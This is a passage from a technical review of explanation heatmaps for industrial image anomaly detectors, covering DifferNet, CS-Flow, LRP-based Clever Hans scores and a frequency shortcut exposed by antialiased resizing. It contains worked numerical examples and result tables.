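‖z‖² / 2 − log |det(∂z/∂y)|.

The first term pulls z towards zero. The second stops the network from shrinking everything to zero, a failure like the collapse of Deep SVDD. To score a new image, both detectors described here use only the first term, plus a constant, so an image scores high if its z is far from zero.

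*Same Same But DifferNet* (Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn, 2020) describes the earlier detector, DifferNet. It passes the photograph through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, at three sizes and averages each filter's grid to a single number, so the flow receives 768 numbers with no information about location. To locate an anomaly, DifferNet computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, blurs it, and adds up the absolute values for the three colours. It also averages the maps from several rotated copies of the photograph.

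As in CutPaste's image-level network, averaging makes the gradient identical in every cell of AlexNet's last grid. The spatial pattern must therefore come from earlier layers, where it depends on which units are active and can pass the gradient on to the pixels. Rudolph and colleagues still found the maps accurate for many types of defect, which they credit to AlexNet's small number of layers and to every feature affecting z. The maps tended to be speckled on larger defects.

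A year later, *Fully Convolutional Cross-Scale-Flows for Image-based Defect Detection* (Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues, 2021) replaced the averaging. Its detector, CS-Flow, has a flow made of convolutional layers, so z keeps the layout of the picture. The built-in map is the squared length of z at each cell of a 24 by 24 grid.

However, the displayed map shows only part of the score. CS-Flow also processes the picture at two smaller sizes, which add grids of 12 by 12 and 6 by 6 cells. The score covers all 756 cells, but the map shows only 576 of them. If the flow has learned the bell curve well, every cell contributes about equally to a good bottle's score, so about 24% of that score comes from cells the operator never sees. Showing all three grids would fix this.

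Most of the detector changed between the two papers. EfficientNet-B5 replaced AlexNet, the largest input grew from 448 to 768 pixels, and a single pass over the image replaced averaging over 64 rotated copies. Detection AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.987. The better feature network alone can't explain the gain, because DifferNet's results dropped heavily when Rudolph and colleagues tried it with EfficientNet-B5.

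The two papers show how a detector can be redesigned to produce its own map, but neither reports a pixel AUROC in its main text, so they offer no numerical evidence that the new map localizes better. Both include example pictures. The CS-Flow paper states that its aim is quick visual feedback for an operator rather than a pixel-precise outline.

### Better agreement, unknown faithfulness

In the two pairs with figures, the built-in map agrees better with the annotators' masks. That makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, because faithfulness depends on how well a map matches its own detector. If CutPaste's image-level network reacted to a bottle's whole rim when only part of it was chipped, a faithful map would mark the whole rim and score lower against a mask of the chip.

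Salehi and colleagues' experiments show how poorly pixel AUROC tracks faithfulness. They computed three gradient maps for their detector, with and without blurring:

| Map | Pixel AUROC without blur | Pixel AUROC with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.862 | 0.905 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the image) | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative gradients on the way down) | 0.844 | 0.901 |

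Salehi and colleagues note that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the image instead of staying faithful to the function it should explain. After blurring, its score is still within half a point of the others. As with FCDD, blurring alone raises the scores, here by 3.6 to 5.7 points. Smoothness could therefore account for much of the gap between gradient maps and built-in maps.

Some recent work treats agreement with labels as faithfulness. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector that also classifies each anomaly as structural, such as a scratch, or logical, such as a wrong number of parts. The paper calls the detector's explanations largely faithful because this classification is correct for 73.8% of anomalies. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to tests based on human labels applies here too.

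### Both maps on one trained detector

A direct comparison would compute both kinds of map for one trained detector, change the pixels each map marks, and see which change lowers the score more. Elrashid and colleagues did this with their recordings of a wood planer. They trained two autoencoders, a standard one and one that learned to fill in masked parts of the spectrogram, and compared each one's built-in error map with five gradient methods. They trained on 4,327 normal recordings and tested on 3,235, of which 105 were anomalous.

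An error map and a gradient map can differ even for a single pixel. If a pixel has value x and reconstruction r(x), its error is (x − r)² and the gradient of that error is 2(x − r)(1 − r′), where r′ is the rate at which the reconstruction changes with x. If two pixels each exceed their reconstructions by 0.5, the error map gives both 0.25. The gradient is 1 for the first pixel if its reconstruction doesn't depend on its value (r′ = 0), and 0.1 for the second if its reconstruction changes almost as much as the pixel does (r′ = 0.9). The gradient correctly shows that a small change to the second pixel would hardly change the score, even though both pixels contribute equally to it.

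For the masked autoencoder, the error map scored highest on faithfulness at the higher cut-offs, and the plain gradient map on agreement with the annotators. The paper plots the faithfulness results without printing the values, so the size of the error map's lead is hard to judge. It measures agreement with F-scores, which penalize both missed intervals and false alarms. The masked autoencoder's gradient map reached 0.63, while the standard autoencoder's best map was its error map, at 0.55. In this small comparison, the kind of map that agreed best with the annotators depended on how the autoencoder was trained.

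The faithfulness test is biased towards error maps, and one of its two versions also depends on human annotations. The first version replaces single time frames at the map's peaks. The second replaces whole seconds, but only those that overlap an interval marked by the annotators. Suppose the detector reacts to a hum that nobody annotated, and a map marks the hum exactly. The second version replaces nothing, so the error stays the same and the map gets a faithfulness of 0, even though it correctly shows what the detector reacted to. Elrashid and colleagues don't say which version their chart shows.

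A brief search found no similar 2025 or 2026 work on photographs, though such a test may exist. Suitable detectors are available. CS-Flow, for example, has a built-in map, and anyone with the trained model can also compute the gradient of its score. Changing the pixels without creating a new anomaly is harder. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that deleting or blurring randomly chosen pixels can change an image classifier's prediction even when most of the content remains. The usual tests often distinguish poorly between real attribution maps and random ones.

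For the aligned objects in MVTec AD, one could replace the marked area with the same area from a photograph of a good product. That might work for CS-Flow if the lighting matched. It would be a poor test for CutPaste, whose network learned its features by detecting pasted rectangles.

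## Relevance propagation on density, autoencoder and one-class detectors

Detectors are easier to compare when one attribution method produces all their heatmaps. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) adapted LRP to three very different detectors and compared the heatmaps with annotators' masks. Often a detector identified the anomalous images, but its heatmap marked the wrong place. The researchers concluded that shortcuts are widespread in anomaly detection. This conclusion holds only if the heatmaps are faithful, and the evidence for that is much better for some of the detectors than for others.

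### Three detectors in one scheme

The simplest of the detectors is kernel density estimation (KDE), which scores a picture by its distance from the training pictures. Let d_j be the squared distance between a new picture and training picture j, which is the squared difference at each pixel, added up over the whole picture. The anomaly score is a soft minimum of these distances,

o = −(1/γ) log(exp(−γd₁) + … + exp(−γd_N)),

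where N is the number of training pictures. The larger the constant γ, the more the nearest training pictures dominate.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, explain why it makes sense to use the minimum distance to the training pictures. A picture is nominal if it resembles any of them, so it is anomalous only if even the nearest one is far away.

The autoencoder's score is ‖x − r(x)‖², the squared distance between a picture x and its reconstruction r(x). The deep one-class model's score is ‖φ(x)‖², the squared length of a feature vector. This is the Deep SVDD formula with its centre at zero, but Kauffmann and colleagues didn't train the network to pull nominal pictures together. For MVTec AD, they took the pretrained classifier VGG-16, removed its top layer and added a linear layer that evens out the normal variation of the 4,096 features. The score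 is therefore close to PaDiM's Mahalanobis distance, but computed once for the whole picture instead of at each position.

All three detectors fit the same scheme:

| Detector | Features | Distance | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | raw pixels | to each training picture | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | raw pixels | to the reconstruction | none |
| Deep one-class model | evened-out VGG-16 features | to zero | none |

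### From the score back to the pixels

LRP goes through these layers in reverse. At each layer, it looks for a nearby point where the layer's output would be zero, then uses a Taylor expansion around that point to work out how much each input contributes to the actual output.

Subtracting the score from every distance brings the soft minimum to zero. Every distance moves by the same amount, so the shares depend only on how sensitive the minimum is to each one. Training picture j gets

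R_j = p_j × o, with p_j = exp(−γd_j) / (exp(−γd₁) + … + exp(−γd_N)).

The nearest training pictures get the most.

A squared distance is zero where the picture equals its template, meaning whatever the detector compares it with. The slope is also zero there, so first-order terms would give every pixel nothing, and the rule uses second-order terms instead. Each pixel i gets its own squared difference (x_i − μ_i)² from the template μ, multiplied by the template's weight. For KDE, the finished map is

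R_i = p₁(x_i − x₁,ᵢ)² + … + p_N(x_i − x_N,ᵢ)².

Suppose a detector with γ = 1 compares a two-pixel picture with two training pictures. The picture differs from the first training picture by 1 at both pixels, and from the second by 0 at the first pixel and 2 at the second. The squared distances are 2 and 4, the score is 1.87, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The map gives 0.88 to the first pixel and 1.36 to the second. These add up to 2.24, more than the score, because the method drops a leftover term between the pooling and distance layers. The term approaches zero as γ grows.

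Only the deep model needs the rules for features. The linear layer at the top passes relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to the output. The layers below set negative outputs to zero, and their rule favours positive contributions. If a_j is the input from unit j and w_jk its weight in unit k, then unit j receives from unit k

a_j(w_jk + λw⁺_jk) / (the same expression summed over all inputs) × R_k,

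where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The constant λ is a free choice that changes the heatmap but not the detector. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit whose output and relevance are both 2. With λ = 0, the inputs get relevances of 3 and −1. With λ = 1, they get 2.4 and −0.4, and with a very large λ, they get nearly 2 and 0.

### The autoencoder's two maps

The autoencoder has no pooling and just one template, its reconstruction. The distance rule then gives each pixel

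R_i = (x_i − r_i(x))²,

which is the autoencoder's built-in map. The post-hoc map and the built-in map are identical here, so neither can be more faithful than the other.

Kauffmann and colleagues get this result by treating the reconstruction as a constant, although it is computed from the picture. The map therefore shows where the errors are, which may not be where their cause is.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned two-pixel pictures in which both pixels are equal, and it reconstructs each pixel as the average of the two. It reconstructs the normal picture (1, 1) exactly. If a defect changes the left pixel to 3, the reconstruction of (3, 1) is (2, 2), so both pixels have an error of 1. Half the score comes from the undamaged right pixel, even though restoring the left pixel to 1 would bring the whole score to zero.

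An attribution method that also followed the score back through the reconstruction could give a different map. Ruff and colleagues warn in their review of anomaly detection that researchers can often write the same detector as a neural network in more than one way, and that the LRP heatmap depends on which version they choose.

### The Clever Hans score

Kauffmann and colleagues measure the mismatch between detection and heatmap with a Clever Hans score:

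Clever Hans score = detection AUROC − cosine similarity between heatmap and mask.

Cosine similarity is 1 if the heatmap is proportional to the mask and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers first set negative heatmap values to zero, so the similarity can't be negative. They report all scores as percentages.

On zippers, the deep model had a detection AUROC of 92.4 and a Clever Hans score of 74.9. The similarity was therefore 92.4 − 74.9 = 17.5. The paper lists the three categories with the highest Clever Hans scores for each detector, and the same subtraction gives the similarity for each:

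| Detector | MVTec AD category | Detection AUROC | Clever Hans score | Implied similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| KDE | grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| KDE | zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep model | toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
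| Deep model | screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep model | zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

Another test used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, where the changed pixels are known exactly. The highest scores were lower there: 31.9 for KDE on dotted lines, 43.2 for the autoencoder on sheared digits, and 59.7 for the deep model on stripes.

The example heatmaps show what the detectors responded to instead. On a piece of wood with small perforations, KDE's relevance was mostly on the grain. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's map marked fine details near the rim. For an open zipper, the deep model's map marked the edge where the fabric meets the white background and mostly missed the opening.

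Detectors with the same accuracy can produce different heatmaps. On MNIST-C, all three detectors separated striped digits perfectly from clean ones, with an AUROC of 100. KDE's map marked the stripes and parts of the digit. The deep model's map marked the edges of the stripes but was zero at the outer border of the image, although the stripes reached it.

### Faults in the detector's structure

The FCDD horse detector learned its shortcuts from training data in which watermarks appeared with horses. Kauffmann and colleagues instead attribute the faults in their cases mainly to how each detector works, so they think more training pictures wouldn't help.

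For KDE, they start from the fact that distances between random points tend to become similar in a space with very many dimensions. Let d̄ be the average of the distances d_j. If the deviations from it are small, exp(−γ(d_j − d̄)) is about 1 − γ(d_j − d̄). The deviations add up to zero, so the N exponentials add up to about N, and

o ≈ d̄ − log(N)/γ.

The average squared distance d̄ equals the squared distance to the mean training picture plus a constant, so KDE measures how far a picture is from that mean. Wood grain runs differently in each piece, so averaging many pictures of wood blurs it out, and the grain of any single piece counts as a deviation.

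The approximation holds only when γ times each deviation is small, which similar distances don't guarantee. Squared distances of 1,000 and 1,010 differ by only 1%, but with γ = 1 the nearer picture gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. KDE then compares each picture with its nearest neighbour instead of the average. The argument about wood still holds, because the neighbour's grain won't line up with the picture's either.

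The autoencoder's reconstruction of an unusual image can be far from anything normal, in which case the difference between the image and its reconstruction has little to do with the defect. On the bottle, the contamination was apparently easier to reconstruct than some normal details at the rim. The deep model's weakness is its features, which come from a classifier network. Such a network is good at ignoring differences that don't matter for its classes, and a defect may consist of exactly those differences.

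The researchers argue that each detector fails in its own way because the categories with the highest scores differ between detectors. This is weak evidence, since all of KDE's top three categories on MVTec AD also appear in another detector's top three, and the two detectors that compare raw pixels share grid and wood.

Structure alone also can't explain a true Clever Hans effect. It can explain why grain adds to a piece of wood's score, but adding up irrelevant grain would normally make a detector worse at finding defects. Grain can produce right answers only if it differs between the good and defective pieces in the test set. Ruff and colleagues draw this conclusion about the same KDE detector and attribute the effect to a spurious correlation in the test data.

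Kauffmann and colleagues combined the three detectors in the hope that their weaknesses would cancel out, putting the scores on a common scale and averaging them. The combined detector had a lower AUROC on MVTec AD than the deep model but also a lower Clever Hans score, and the researchers rank it first when both measures are considered. Its heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped the defects more often. The researchers therefore expect it to generalize better, but they didn't test it on new conditions.

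### What the score measures

The Clever Hans score rises with detection accuracy, even if the heatmaps stay the same. Over the 15 categories of MVTec AD, the average AUROC is 63.6 for KDE, 63.1 for the autoencoder and 87.9 for the deep model. With equally good heatmaps, the deep model would still have a Clever Hans score about 24 points higher than the other two. This explains some of the deep model's apparent weakness. The combined detector has a similar advantage over the deep model because its AUROC is lower.

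The Clever Hans score can mislead when a detector does no better than chance. If all three detectors had the deep model's similarity of 20.4 on toothbrushes, the scores would be 76.0 for the deep model, 72.9 for KDE and 29.0 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder would look best because its AUROC of 49.4 is no better than guessing. Conversely, KDE's third-highest score on MNIST-C is for spattered digits, even though it isn't getting right answers for the wrong reasons there. Its AUROC is 44.5, which is worse than chance.

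Cosine similarity has problems of its own, because it depends on how spread out the heatmap is. Here are three imaginary maps, each with a single value over the area it marks:

- One marks the whole of a crack that covers 1% of the picture, along with the glass around it, for a total of 9%. Its similarity is 0.33, although its pixel AUROC is 0.96.
- One marks only pixels inside the mask, but just 4% of them, such as the edge of a stain. Its similarity is 0.2.
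- One has the same value everywhere and carries no information. If the defect covers 3% of the picture, its similarity is 0.17.

The deep model's similarity on zippers was also about 0.17. That could mean that the model relies on a serious shortcut, that the map covers the right place but is patchy, or that the map is too diffuse to interpret. FCDD's map might also score poorly on this measure simply because it is blurred.

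### The grain of the wood

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can mislead about why a detector rejected something. Suppose the grain of a piece of wood covers 18,000 dark pixels and a stain covers another 2,000, all with a squared difference of 0.1. The grain adds 1,800 to the score and the stain adds 200. If good pieces score between 1,750 and 1,850, a threshold of 1,900 catches every such stain.

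In this example the detector rejects the piece because of the stain and would accept it without it. But the heatmap puts 90% of the relevance on the grain, and its similarity to the mask is 0.32, the value the paper's figures imply for KDE on wood. LRP explains the whole score, starting from zero, but an operator wants to know why this piece scored higher than a good one. Comparing this piece's heatmap with those of good pieces would tell the operator more.

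An experiment by Ruff and colleagues helps distinguish this harmless explanation from a real shortcut. They replaced KDE's distance with one that effectively blurs the pictures horizontally, which weakens the vertical grain but, they say, leaves the anomalies intact. The similarity between heatmap and mask rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, and the detection AUROC fell from 94.7 to 87.

If the grain had been only background, removing it should have improved detection or made little difference. The fall suggests that the grain helped to separate the test pictures, and the researchers regard 87 as the more realistic estimate of how well KDE would do on new wood. But the blur could also have weakened narrow defects, in which case the new detector is worse. Testing stained wood without stripes and good wood with strong stripes would show which explanation is right. The review recommends collecting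 such pictures, but as extra data to improve the detector.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) later tested a closely related detector on photographs shrunk with a smoother method. Its F-score on wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, so its decisions evidently depended on fine detail. A version that blurred all its pictures in both training and testing scored 0.95 on the original photographs, which shows that it could find the defects without that detail.

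### Checks on the heatmaps themselves

Unlike the 2020 paper, the 2018 paper tests whether changing the marked pixels changes the score. It does this for the one-class support vector machine (SVM), a relative of KDE that keeps only some of the training pictures and gives each its own weight. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon developed the pooling and distance rules for this detector.

In one test, they trained the detector on pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten digit of one class on the left and a blank on the right. When they put a digit on the right, nearly all the relevance went there. When they also replaced the left digit with one of another class, the relevance was split between both sides, as it should be.

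For comparison, they used a Gaussian with a separate variance for each pixel. The right side was always blank in training, so its pixels had almost no variance, and any mark there outweighed a wrong digit on the left. The Gaussian's map gave the left side little weight, which the researchers call incorrect. But each pixel's value in that map is its exact share of the Gaussian's score, apart from a constant, so the map correctly showed that the left side contributed little to the score. The test therefore measures whether a detector and its map together find the planted change, but a failure doesn't show which of them is at fault.

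Their other test adapts perturbation to anomaly detection. They trained the SVM on small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs and then removed pixels from its distance calculation, starting with the most relevant. Removing a pixel sets its difference from every stored patch to zero, so it can't create a new anomaly. The anomaly score fell faster when pixels were removed in the order given by the LRP-style map than when the order came from gradients, the difference from the nearest stored patch, an edge filter or random selection.

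This is good evidence against gradients for such detectors. The gradient of a plain distance has the same size however far away the picture is, and it can be zero halfway between two groups of normal pictures, even though the score there is high. It is weaker evidence for the LRP-style map, because the map consists of weighted squared differences from the stored patches, and the test removes those same differences. The result also doesn't correspond to any real picture, since a pixel can't match all the stored patches at once.

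These tests apply fairly well to KDE, which has the same kind of distance and pooling layers. They are hardly necessary for the autoencoder, because its map sums exactly to its score. Replacing the contamination in the bottle with clean glass would still be useful, to see whether the errors at the rim disappear, as they do for the undamaged pixel in the two-pixel example.

The deep model has the highest Clever Hans scores and the least support for its heatmaps. Its relevance passes through many layers, and the result depends on λ. The edge of the zipper's fabric is a sharp, high-contrast line, so Rudin's criticism that saliency maps tend to highlight edges may apply to this heatmap. To check, one could replace the open part of the zipper with closed teeth from a good one and score the picture again, then do the same with the edge of the fabric. If only the new teeth lowered the score, the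 heatmap was wrong, because the detector had responded to the open teeth and not to the fabric.

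## A shortcut in the image frequencies

The watermark on the horse photographs sat in one corner, so a heatmap could mark it. A detector can also depend on something with no particular location, such as fine noise all over the image. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2025) describes such a case. Kauffmann and colleagues used a form of LRP that divides an anomaly score among image frequencies as well as pixels. When they then switched to a better method of shrinking the test images, two very different detectors got worse.

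### A detector that compares raw pixels

The detector they analysed, D2Neighbors, is almost the same as kernel density estimation. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared pixel distances to the training images. D2Neighbors differs only in averaging the exponentials instead of summing them, which adds the same constant to every score. The researchers set γ so that, on average, about a quarter of the training images have a real influence on a score, or about 52 of the 209 training bottles in MVTec AD.

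D2Neighbors knows nothing about bottles or wood, yet it did surprisingly well on five of the 15 categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Kauffmann and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are defective) and recall (the share of defective images that the detector flags) as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

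They kept the categories where F1 was above 0.9 and asked what the detector was responding to.

### Dividing the score by frequency

Any image is a sum of cosine patterns. The lowest frequency is a uniform tint, the next ones are broad gradients, and the highest is a chequerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel. The discrete cosine transform measures how much of each pattern an image contains. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 patterns per colour channel, as many as it has pixels, so the transform can be reversed exactly.

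LRP normally stops at the pixels. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) extends it by adding two layers in front of a trained model. The first transforms the input into frequencies and the second transforms it back. The model receives the same input as before, so its output doesn't change and it needs no retraining. But LRP can now continue past the pixels and stop between the two layers, where the input is represented as frequencies. The total relevance stays the same.

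They developed the method for recordings, where a single point in time means little to a person. One of their networks infers a speaker's sex from the raw sound wave. The ordinary LRP map spread the relevance over the loud parts of the recording, which didn't reveal the network's strategy. In the frequency view, the relevance was concentrated at a pitch of 180 to 200 hertz, which is typical of female voices, and at its overtones.

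For D2Neighbors, the arithmetic is short. Let Δ be the difference between the new image and one training image, and let v_k be the k-th cosine pattern, scaled to length 1. The patterns are perpendicular to each other, so

‖Δ‖² = (v₁·Δ)² + (v₂·Δ)² + …,

and each term is one frequency's share of the distance. The joint share of pixel i and frequency k is

Δ_i × v_k,i × (v_k·Δ).

Adding these joint shares over all frequencies gives Δ_i², the pixel's share in the ordinary map, and adding them over all pixels gives (v_k·Δ)². LRP first divides the score among the training images, as it does for kernel density estimation, and then divides each image's part in proportion to the joint shares.

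An image of two pixels has just two patterns, (1, 1)/√2 for the low frequency and (1, −1)/√2 for the high one. Here are three possible differences from a training image:

| Difference | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, both pixels are brighter than they should be, as a stronger lamp might make them. In the second, one is brighter and the other darker, as camera noise might make them. The pixel map is the same for both rows, so you can't use it to tell the lamp from the noise. This is true whether the detector computes the map itself or LRP derives it afterwards, because either way the map has only one number per place.

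In the joint view (third row), pixel 1 gets 3 from the low frequency and 1 from the high frequency, and pixel 2 gets 1.5 and −0.5. The negative value means that the high-frequency pattern partly cancels the low-frequency one at pixel 2.

On a full-sized image, a map of noise would look speckled and a map of a lighting change would look smooth. But many methods blur their maps before displaying them, which removes this difference.

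### What the fine detail contributed

The ordinary pixel maps for D2Neighbors looked fairly good, with most of the relevance on the defects and a smaller but noticeable part on the background. Someone checking these maps for a watermark would probably have approved the detector.

Filtering the maps by frequency band showed that the background part came mostly from high frequencies, while the true defects appeared mainly in the middle of the range. In the high band, the maps marked the rim of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes of the wood and the individual hairs of the toothbrush, none of which usually indicates a defect.

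Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to the detector's structure. A squared distance weights every frequency equally, and most of the 50,176 frequencies describe fine detail, so fine detail strongly affects the total. A supervised classifier can learn from its labels that noise is irrelevant, but D2Neighbors has no labels or training from which it could learn this.

The frequency charts average over defective test images only. They show that high frequencies add to the scores of defective products, but not whether they add more than they do for good products. Checking this would require the same chart for the good test images.

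### A better way to shrink a photograph

The bottle photographs in MVTec AD are 900 pixels wide, and the detectors need images 224 pixels wide. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the quickest method, keeps about one pixel in 16 and discards the rest. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that this turns fine patterns into coarser ones that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a row of pixels alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every third pixel gives the same sequence, but the stripes now appear three times as wide.

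Antialiasing prevents most of this by blurring the image before shrinking it, using a wider blur when the image shrinks more. The blur also reduces noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts its variance to a sixteenth, while nearest-neighbour resizing leaves the variance unchanged.

The choice often depends on a software default. When Parmar and colleagues compared image libraries, Pillow adapted its blur to how much the image was shrunk, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. An engineer who switches libraries may therefore change the data unintentionally.

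Kauffmann and colleagues simulated such a replacement. They trained their detectors on images shrunk with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method, then tested them on images shrunk the same way and on images shrunk with antialiasing in Pillow. They also tested PatchCore. The table shows F1 before and after the switch. The last column shows the F1 of a trivial detector that flags every image in MVTec AD's standard test sets.

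| Category | D2Neighbors before | D2Neighbors after | PatchCore before | PatchCore after | Flagging every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

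When image quality improved and nothing else changed, D2Neighbors went from missing 4% of the defective images to missing 26%. In a factory, the defective products it missed would go on to the customer.

The F1 scores before the switch are less impressive when compared with the last column. The test sets contain far more defective images than good ones (109 against 23 for capsules), so flagging every image as defective already gives a high F1. On capsules and pills, neither detector did noticeably better than that before the switch. An F1 above 0.9 was therefore a weak criterion for choosing categories in which D2Neighbors works. Wood and toothbrushes are more convincing examples, because D2Neighbors clearly beat the trivial detector on them before the switch and its F1 fell afterward.

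### Why less noise means more missed defects

Surprisingly, cleaner images can harm a detector. Suppose the broad features of two photographs of good bottles contribute 100 to the squared distance between them, and the noise in each photograph adds 50, for a total of 200. A crack adds 30, so a cracked bottle scores 230, and a threshold of 215 separates it from a good one.

Antialiasing removes the noise from the new photographs but not from the stored ones. The good bottle now scores 150 and the cracked one 180. Both are below 215, so the detector accepts the cracked bottle. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, also describes how a detector can treat every image as normal when the data has less noise.

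In this example the crack still adds its full 30, so moving the threshold to 165 would fix all the errors. It is unclear how much of the real loss could be fixed this way, because Kauffmann and colleagues report only F1 and the rate of missed defects, which both depend on the threshold. Reporting detection AUROC before and after the switch would have made this clear. If the AUROC had stayed the same, the detectors would have needed only a new threshold, which a factory could set from a few new photographs of good bottles.

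How strongly noise affects the score depends on how the detector adds up differences. If a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 and noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1, their contributions are:

| Rule | Defect | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences | 10 | 100 |
| Squared differences | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth powers | 10 | 0.1 |

The average results fit this explanation. After the switch, F1 was 0.74 with plain differences, 0.80 with squares and 0.83 with fourth powers. In the capsule photographs, which are full of fine noise from the rough surface under the capsules, F1 with plain differences dropped from 0.91 to 0.45. But fourth powers did worst of the three on bottles and toothbrushes after the switch, so noise doesn't fully explain the results.

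### PatchCore and the toothbrushes

Kauffmann and colleagues take PatchCore's fall from 0.92 to 0.85 as a sign that irrelevant high frequencies can affect even a sophisticated detector. But about three quarters of that fall comes from the toothbrush category. On the other four categories, PatchCore lost about two points on average.

Their explanation for the toothbrushes also doesn't sound much like a shortcut. The defects there include thin bent hairs, and they suggest that antialiasing weakens these so much that the hairs no longer get through PatchCore's feature network. The detector is supposed to find bent hairs, so if this is right, PatchCore had been responding to real defects and antialiasing hid the evidence of them.

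Nearest-neighbour images also aren't PatchCore's usual input. The researchers say that their F1 scores differ from the originally published ones mainly because of the resizing method. PatchCore is therefore already at a disadvantage in the "before" column.

### Blurring the input

To remedy this, Kauffmann and colleagues put a layer in front of each detector that applies an 11-by-11-pixel Gaussian blur. They then retrained the detectors with the layer in place, so training and test images go through the same blur.

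In the two-pixel example, the strongest possible blur replaces both pixels with their average. The difference (1, 1) is unchanged and still contributes 2 to the distance. The difference (1, −1) becomes (0, 0) and contributes nothing. Blurring thus gives the high frequencies less weight.

| Detector | Before the switch | After | With blur, before | With blur, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
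| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the blur, the resizing method hardly matters. PatchCore reaches 0.98 on toothbrushes after the switch, so the antialiased images still contain enough evidence of the defects, but PatchCore couldn't use it after training on unblurred images.

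On the original images, the blur mostly improved performance and did almost no harm. This is useful in a factory, but it counts against the claim that D2Neighbors was right for the wrong reasons. If fine noise had been producing the right answers on the test set, removing it should have lowered performance there. The results fit better with noise that inflated the anomaly scores of good and defective items alike and made the threshold depend on the resizing method. That is a serious weakness, and the frequency analysis was valuable for finding it, but it differs from the horse watermark, which did produce correct labels.

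A useful control would be to train and test PatchCore on antialiased images without the blur. It might do just as well, in which case the lesson would be to use the same resizing method throughout. The blur might also hurt detection on products whose defects are hairline cracks, since its 11-pixel window is about 5% of the width of these images. The experiment covers only five categories.

### A map that looks the same while the scores drop

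The preprint applies the frequency analysis only to D2Neighbors and doesn't examine PatchCore's own anomaly map. The journal version may go further. PatchCore's toothbrush maps from before and after the switch would have been interesting to see, though the usual colouring might have hidden the problem.

The reason is that many heatmaps, including most of those in the FCDD paper, are rescaled so that their colours depend only on the values within one image. For example, suppose a detector scores an image by the largest value in its map and rejects anything above 9.5. It rejects an image whose map has the values 2, 4 and 10. Subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the new maximum gives 0, 0.25 and 1. If the noise disappears and every value drops by 1, to 1, 3 and 9, the detector accepts the product, but the rescaled map is still 0, 0.25 and 1. Halving the original values to 1, 2 and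 5 would also give the same rescaled map.

An operator would see a bright red spot on the defect both times. Even a faithful built-in map wouldn't prevent this, because the information is lost when the map is displayed. A fixed colour scale, based on a set of good products and with the threshold marked, would show the values falling but not the cause.

Post-hoc attribution has an advantage in finding the cause, because FCDD and PatchCore compute their maps on a grid of image locations and can't convert them to frequencies. The virtual layer can go in front of any model, and Vielhaben and colleagues point out that it works with attribution methods other than LRP. But LRP through PatchCore would need rules for a deep network, and its heatmaps would be harder to trust than those for D2Neighbors, where the shares follow directly from the distance. A simpler check, which needs no heatmap, is to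 blur some good images or resize them again and see whether their scores change.

### Changed lighting on MVTec AD 2

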